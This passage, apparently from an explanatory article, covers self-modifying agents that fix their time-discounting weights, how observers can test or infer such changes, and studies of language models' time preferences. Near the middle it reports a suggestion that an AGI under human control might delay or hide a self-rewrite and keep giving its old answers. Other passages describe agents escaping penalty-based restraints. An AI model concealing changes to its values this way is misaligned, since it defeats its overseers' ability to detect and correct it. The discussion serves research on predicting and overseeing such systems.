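The game is also hard to play. Lattimore and Hutter's agent has to know all its future weights at every step. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) reports very limited progress in finding such equilibria with continuous-time reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. An agent with fixed weights only has to find the plan that is best by those weights.

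### A lock that wears off

Some agents might be able to fix their weights only for a limited time. Suppose the agent with the four-day cake can lock its weights until the end of day 1. Day 1's self then eats 24 units, as day 0's self wanted. On day 2 the weights slide again, so that day's self eats 18.7 of the remaining 28 units instead of the planned 16. By day 0's weights, this is 0.55 units worse than a permanent rewrite, while no rewrite is 1.3 units worse. A one-day lock therefore gives the agent more than half the benefit of a permanent one.

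If the agent can renew the lock, even a short one may become permanent. Suppose the lock expires on day 2. On day 1 the agent still has day 0's weights, and by those weights it would be worse off if they started to shift the next day. So it has a reason to renew the lock before it expires, still counting from day 0.

Locking in preferences doesn't work if the lock restricts only the agent's actions. An agent that waits because of a fine still weighs outcomes differently as time passes. When the fine expires, it may want to bind its later selves again, but to the preferences it has by then.

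### Mistakes in the new weights

The agent might also write the wrong weights. Suppose it means to use κ = 1 but writes κ = 0.5. Its successor would then divide the 52 units of cake into 22.1, 16.6 and 13.3. By day 0's weights, this loses only 0.15 of a unit, so the flawed rewrite is still much better than none. Over longer periods, as we saw with the exponential successors, a poor choice of weights can be worse than no rewrite.

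The successor wouldn't correct the mistake, because it would judge the correction by the mistaken weights. Even if it found a record showing that its predecessor had meant to write κ = 1, it would have no reason to care.

In Miller and Yampolskiy's other version of the rewrite, the successor wants whatever it thinks its past self wanted, so it would care about a mistake and could correct it if it found evidence of one. The agent would have to weigh this advantage against the risk of a faulty memory.

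### The cost of slight inconsistency

Another possible fault is that the weights don't stay completely fixed. Lattimore and Hutter's result on small errors limits how much this can cost. They first measure how far apart the weights at two times are. For times j and k, let gap(j, k) be the sum of the differences between the two sets of weights, ignoring signs, over all dates from the later of the two times onwards. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, then

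first self's loss ≤ rest + gap(1, t) + gap(1, 2) + gap(2, 3) + … + gap(t − 1, t),

where "rest" is the expected value, under the first self's best plan, of everything from time t onwards. If there are no rewards from time t on, the weights on those dates don't matter, and both "rest" and gap(1, t) can be set to zero.

The choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday illustrates the limit on the loss. On Monday the sliding agent gives these days weights of 1/2 and 1/3, and on Tuesday it gives them 1 and 1/2. Halving Tuesday's weights to 1/2 and 1/4 doesn't affect the agent's choices, and leaves a gap of 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 between the weights it gives Wednesday on Monday and on Tuesday. The weight it gives Wednesday on Wednesday itself can also be scaled to 1/4, so it adds nothing to the gap. Since the largest reward is 30 rather than 1, the loss can be at most 30 × 1/12 = 2.5. Monday's self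 actually loses 2. If Tuesday's reward were just over 15 instead of 16, the agent would still take it, and the loss would be almost 2.5.

The bound is small only if the total change in the weights is small. A small change at each step isn't enough, because the changes can add up. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gives no weight to the current step and a small weight δ to each later step up to some final date. At any step it can settle for a steady stream of rewards, but by waiting it can get slightly better ones. Since it doesn't care about the current step, it always waits, and ends up with just one reward near the end.

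With δ = 0.01 and 100 steps, the weights change by only 0.01 at each step, but the first self loses nearly everything. A rewritten agent whose reference date moved forward slightly every day might also end up far from its original plan.

A successor may also save computation by ignoring everything more than a certain number of steps ahead. This can make it time-inconsistent, because the cut-off moves forward as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter's bound implies that the effect is small if the successor looks far enough ahead and its original weights have a finite sum.

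### Agents that choose imperfectly

The rewrite could also go wrong if the agent isn't good enough at choosing. Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification is harmless for a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy, but Tětek and colleagues show that this needn't hold for one that makes small mistakes. Their agent discounts by a constant factor γ and gets between 0 and 1 at each step. At the start, its policy, including any self-modifications, may fall short of the best possible value by up to ε. At step t, by the standards of that time, it may then lose as much as

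ε / γᵗ⁻¹,

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything it could have gained.

A loss of x at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹x at the start, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε at the start can accept a much larger one later. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the possible loss grows from 0.1 at first to about 1 by step 23 and the maximum of 10 by step 45. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. It keeps replacing its policy, acts perfectly for a while, and then acts as badly as possible forever. If it couldn't modify itself and fell short by at most ε at every point, its loss would never grow.

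Other errors don't grow in this way. If the agent chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too low a discount factor, it loses no more with self-modification than without it. This is because it never adopts a policy that looks worse to it, and the standard it judges by stays almost right. If its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step and γ = 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. A small error in the successor's goals may therefore do less harm than small errors in its choices.

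These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate like this. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that these changes have no other effects, that it doesn't care about the changes as such, and that nobody corrects it. They also assume that the agent is separate from its environment and runs forever.

The results also assume exponential discounting, so they don't apply directly to a sliding agent or to its calendar-indexed successor. But the reasoning behind the limit needs only fixed weights. If the successor's weights are 1/(1 + m) and the total value is finite, a loss at age m counts for 1/(1 + m) as much on day 0, so the possible loss is ε(1 + m). With ε = 0.1, that is 4.5 at age 44, when the exponential agent could lose everything. The possible loss still grows without bound, but linearly with the agent's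 age instead of exponentially.

By the first self's weights, the loss from this never exceeds ε, so an agent that really cares less about later dates has little reason to prevent it. Tětek and colleagues are concerned with cases where the designers care about the long run and included a discount factor only to make planning easier.

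## What can be predicted about an AI that has modified itself?

Miller and Yampolskiy observe that theorists often use the economists' utility function to describe an artificial general intelligence, because they expect it to start out rational or make itself so. For choices over time, this suggests that an advanced AI will make itself coherent. If the rewrite succeeds, that prediction is correct and has some use, since the successor won't reverse its choices between rewards due at different dates. But an observer can't infer from this coherence how patient the successor will be.

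Suppose that six systems are all time-consistent, and on day 100 each can have 10 that day or 10.5 on day 101:

| Discounting before the rewrite | Date of rewrite | Factor from day 100 to day 101 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | none needed | 0.90 | takes 10 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | day 0 | 0.99 | waits |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | day 95 | 0.86 | takes 10 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.8, δ = 0.96 | day 0 | 0.96 | waits |
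| Equal weight on the next 30 days | day 80 | 1 | waits |
| Equal weight on the next 30 days | day 0 | none, past its deadline | indifferent |

To predict these choices, an observer needs to know how each system discounted before the rewrite, when the rewrite happened, and what limited it. A program that always counts from the present can't store weights for fixed dates, and a system that wrote the wrong κ will keep it.

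Miller and Yampolskiy think that if an AGI's utility function emerged unpredictably from its code, it would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This argument is based on the number of possible discount functions, and training might favour some of them over others. Still, an observer has little reason to assume that the system started with exponential discounting.

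### A test with two delays and two dates

An observer who can offer the system choices may not need to know its history. On each of two dates, the observer measures the system's discount factor for a one-day wait that starts now and for a one-day wait that starts in ten days. To find the first factor, the observer asks for the smallest reward tomorrow that the system would accept in place of a reward of 10 today. If the answer is 20, the factor is 10/20, or 0.5. The observer finds the second factor by asking the same question about rewards ten and eleven days away.

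| Agent | Day 0, near | Day 0, far | Day 10, near | Day 10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sliding hyperbola, κ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Hyperbola fixed on day 0, κ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The exponential agent's factors are all equal. Both hyperbolic agents have lower factors for the near future than for the far future. Over time, the sliding agent's factors stay the same, while the fixed agent's rise. The two hyperbolic agents give identical answers on day 0, so an observer can't tell them apart by questioning them only on that day.

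The wait from day 10 to day 11 is the far wait when judged on day 0 and the near wait when judged on day 10. A time-consistent agent applies the same discount factor to it on both days. Halevy made this comparison with his students.

The observer can then use the system's answers today to predict its later choices, but which answers to use depends on whether the agent is sliding or fixed. Suppose the system will be able to choose between 10 on day 10 and 12 on day 11. A sliding agent will make that choice the way it now chooses between today and tomorrow, and it will take the 10. A fixed agent will follow its current preference between day 10 and day 11, and it will wait.

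Some other agents could give misleading results. A quasi-hyperbolic agent that fixed its weights on day 0 would show two equal factors on day 10, so it would look like an ordinary exponential discounter to an observer who arrived after the rewrite. An agent learning how reliable a promise is can show the same rising factors as a rewritten one, though offering rewards from a new source might distinguish the two. If the rewards are money that agents can borrow and lend freely, every agent will show the market's factor, so the observer should offer something they can't trade.

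The system might also hide how it has changed. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AGI under human control might delay rewriting itself to avoid revealing that it could depart from its programmers' purposes. An AGI that had already rewritten itself could keep answering as it did before. If its choices had real consequences, though, it would have to give up rewards to keep up the pretence.

### Working backwards from one factor

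Suppose the observer knows that a system has fixed hyperbolic weights, but doesn't know κ or the date of the rewrite. The observer measures a one-day factor of 0.98. At age m, this factor is tomorrow's weight divided by today's:

(1 + κm) / (1 + κm + κ) = (1/κ + m) / (1/κ + m + 1).

Setting this equal to 0.98, or 49/50, gives

1/κ + m = 49.

This equation fits a system with κ = 1 that rewrote itself 48 days ago, one with κ = 0.1 that rewrote itself 39 days ago, and one with κ = 1/49 that rewrote itself today. Observing more choices can't distinguish these cases, because the ratio between any two of the system's current weights depends only on the sum 1/κ + m. The observer can still infer that the rewrite happened less than 49 days ago, since 1/κ must be positive.

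The sum is enough to predict the system's trade-offs. The system now values a reward 100 days away at 49/149, or about 0.33, of an immediate one. Its one-day factor is 49/50, or 0.98, and in ten days, when m has grown by ten, it will be 59/60, or about 0.983. An exponential agent with a one-day factor of 0.98 would value the same reward at only 0.13, and its one-day factor would stay at 0.98.

The value of κ matters if the operators want to restore an unmodified backup. If a log shows that the rewrite happened 39 days ago, κ is 0.1 and the backup will have a one-day factor of 0.91. If it happened 48 days ago, κ is 1 and the factor will be 0.5.

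We can also work out when the rewrite happened from measurements taken before and after it. Suppose a sliding system has a one-day factor of 0.5 on day 0, so its κ is 1. On day 10 the factor is 6/7, so 1/κ + m = 6. That means m is 5, and the system rewrote itself on day 5.

Real measurements would be less exact. If the observer knows only that the factor is between 0.975 and 0.985, the sum is between 39 and 66. With that much error, the observer could not detect the expected rise of 0.003 over ten days. After 100 days the factor should be about 0.993, which the observer could distinguish from an unchanged 0.98.

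### Inferring what a system wants from what it does

These tests assume the observer knows how much the system values each reward, but often an observer can only watch what it does. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer an agent's reward function, the value it places on each outcome, from its behaviour. Most of this research assumes exponential discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines what an observer could learn from agents that discount in other ways.

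In their example, an agent with κ = 1 can buy a gym membership (worth −1 to it), then exercise (−16) and enjoy the benefits one step later (30). It can also go home (0) before or after buying the membership. At the start, the agent values the plan to buy the membership and exercise at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After buying the membership, it values exercising and its benefits at −16 + 15 = −1.

A naive agent therefore buys the membership and goes home, while a sophisticated one never buys it. Skalse and Abate also define a "resolute" agent, which keeps using the weights it had at the start, as a rewritten agent does. The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises.

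Skalse and Abate assume that the observer knows the environment, the agent's discount function and how the agent plans, and can watch the agent for as long as necessary. The agent usually picks the better action, and the observer can infer how much better it is from how often the agent picks the worse one. For naive and sophisticated agents, the observer can therefore learn how the available actions compare in each situation, but not how the rewards behind them are spread over time.

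This becomes a problem when the observer wants to predict an agent that discounts differently. Skalse and Abate prove that for any reward function, there is another that leads to the same behavior in the observed agent but different behavior in the agent being predicted. This holds whenever the two agents apply different discount factors to the first step, in any environment of limited length where actions affect what happens next.

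The gym example shows why this matters for a rewrite. An observer sees a naive agent buy a membership and go home. The reward function above would explain this, but so would one in which buying is worth 1 to the agent, exercising −2 and the benefits 2. In the second case, the agent likes having the membership and never meant to exercise. In both cases, the agent values buying at 1 more than going home, and later values exercising at 1 less than going home, so both explanations predict the same choices and the same rate of mistakes.

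Now suppose the agent fixes its weights before buying a membership. If the first explanation is true, its successor will exercise, because the whole plan is worth 1 and buying the membership without using it is worth −1. If the second is true, the successor will still go home, because it values buying the membership alone at 1 and the whole plan at only 1 − 1 + 0.67 = 0.67. An observer could not tell which to expect by watching the agent in this environment before the rewrite, however long they watched.

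Observing the agent in several environments might reduce the ambiguity, an approach that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch examined in earlier work for exponential discounters. But Skalse and Abate assume the observer has the correct discount function, and leave open what happens when the observer has the wrong one, as would an observer who hadn't noticed a rewrite.

### Systems meant to be short-sighted

Developers might want a system to care only about the near future so that it doesn't make long-range plans. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, note that a short-sighted system poses different risks from one that can scheme over long periods. Whether it would stay short-sighted after fixing its weights depends on its original discount function. The table gives the value of a reward 30 days away, as a share of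 the value of the same reward now:

| Design | At the rewrite | 10 days later | 100 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.5 | one billionth | one billionth | one billionth |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 10 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

At the rewrite, the system with κ = 10 values the distant reward about a tenth as much as the one with κ = 1. Ten days later the two are almost equally patient, so a steeper hyperbola gives the developers very little lasting protection. The results of a patience test at launch would also go out of date, even though the system's code had not changed.

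A short horizon that moves forward with the present fails differently, because fixing the weights turns it into a deadline. Suppose a system with a 30-day horizon fixes its weights on day 0. On day 20, it can gain 5 if it accepts a loss of 100 on day 31. Without the rewrite, it would refuse, because the loss is only 11 days away. The rewritten system accepts, because the loss falls after its day-30 deadline. If developers relied on later penalties to restrain the system, those penalties would stop working as the deadline approached.

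A system that cares only about the current step gains nothing from changing what its later selves want, so it has no reason to rewrite itself. But it also has no reason to resist a rewrite, and might accept one for a tiny immediate reward.

Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers who can choose an AGI's utility function to make its preferences time-consistent, which would somewhat simplify aligning it with human values. Developers who want a short-sighted system need more than this, because preferences with a fixed deadline or growing patience are also time-consistent. The system must also treat the same delay the same way at every date. If it adds up weighted rewards, only exponential discounting meets both conditions. The single-step system is the extreme case, with a discount factor of δ = 0.

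### What language models choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the time preferences of language models in *Utility Engineering* by asking them to choose between $1,000 now and sums from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, then fitted exponential and hyperbolic curves to the results.

A hyperbola fitted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, but an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Hyperbolas also fitted better as models grew larger. This trend covers only models whose answers produced a consistent curve, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded the rest.

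*EconEvals* (2025), with data up to January 2026, used a finer scale. It asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and repeated each question 20 times. GPT-5's choices implied yearly interest rates of 5.4, 5.2, 4.7 and 4.9 per cent at the four delays. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's choices implied rates of 24.8, 12.4, 12.0 and 9.0 per cent.

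Each of these rates is an average over the whole delay. If they are continuously compounded, the following yearly rates apply within each part of the five years:

| Model | First month | Months 2–6 | Months 7–12 | Years 2–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 6% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| o4-mini | 3% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 25% | 10% | 12% | 8% |

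GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus come close to exponential discounting. GPT-4o looks more like a quasi-hyperbolic discounter, discounting steeply over the first month and at a nearly constant rate after that. A hyperbola with the same first-month discount would still imply a rate of about 12 per cent in months 2 to 6. So GPT-4o fits a hyperbola in one study but not in the other. The studies differed in stakes and wording, and in *EconEvals* the model was choosing for someone else.

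*Artificial Finance* (2025) proposes estimating β and δ from a model's answers about one-year and ten-year delays. Two parameters can fit any two answers, so this can't show whether the model is quasi-hyperbolic. Applying the same method to Gemini's one-year and five-year rates gives a β of about 0.96 and a δ of about 0.92. With these values, Gemini would need about $104.50 in a month to give up $100 now, but its choices in *EconEvals* put the figure at about $102.10.

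The answers may also reflect ideas about money more than time preference. A model that based its answers on savings accounts would be expected to give rates near 5 per cent. When *EconEvals* told models which interest rate the user wanted, the models chose accordingly in at least 94 per cent of cases. In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, partly on the grounds that $5 wasn't worth the trouble of tracking a later payment.

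### Do the models have stable discount functions?

Within *EconEvals*, most models answered regularly. Adding one of 36 names for the user made no significant difference to the rates of the six models tested this way. Other studies found much less order:

- Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, found that every model they tested discounted more steeply than people do. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the opposite two years later, with fitted values of κ three to eight times lower than for people. The models and the questions had both changed.
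- Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be oriented towards the future or the present, and then offered them sums of about 20 cents. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini shifted about as far as the test allowed. GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction, and Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial.
- In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose relative to the delay.

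Some models don't reliably account for dates. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Only leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family chose the smaller sum in 95 to 100 per cent of cases.

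Some models have a fairly stable discount function for one kind of question, but the evidence doesn't show that it carries over to others. *Utility Engineering* and *EconEvals* also don't show whether the discount weights move forward as the present does, because they measured every delay from a single present.

There is a reason to expect sliding in a model with frozen parameters. If the model doesn't know the date or remember its earlier choices, it will answer the same question the same way next month, apart from random variation. Its preferences are then time-invariant, so if its discount rate falls with delay, it must be time-inconsistent.

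Given its rates in the table, Gemini 3 Pro Preview should prefer $101.50 in six months to $100 in five months, but five months later it should prefer the immediate $100. *EconEvals* never offered a choice between two delayed payments, so this prediction remains untested. A system that sees the date and keeps a memory might also behave differently. Researchers looking for calendar-indexed weights would have to put dates in the questions and vary the date given as today.

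### Changing a model's time preferences

No model rewrote its own time preferences in these experiments, but Mazeika and colleagues did ask models to rate futures in which the models' preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models rated severe reversals lower, though the researchers stress that this doesn't show current models actively resisting changes to their values. It is also unclear how such an attitude would affect a rewrite. A sliding agent that disliked reversals would have a further reason to fix its weights, but one that disliked any change to its preferences might leave its discounting formula alone.

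Researchers have changed a model's time preferences from outside. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) compared Qwen3-32B's internal activity when it processed short-term and long-term answers to the same questions. They then added the difference, as a fixed vector, to the model's activity while it answered new questions about money.

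Without this steering, the later payment had to be on average 2.67 times as large for the model to choose to wait, over delays from one hour to ten years. Strong steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and equally strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. A random vector of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects. Mráz and Shenk caution that the vector may also capture other differences between the answers, such as how abstract they are.

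A system with access to its own activations might one day use this method on itself. But a constant steering vector would change how it weighs delays without tying those weights to dates. To imitate hyperbolic weights tied to calendar dates, the system would have to adjust the steering over time.
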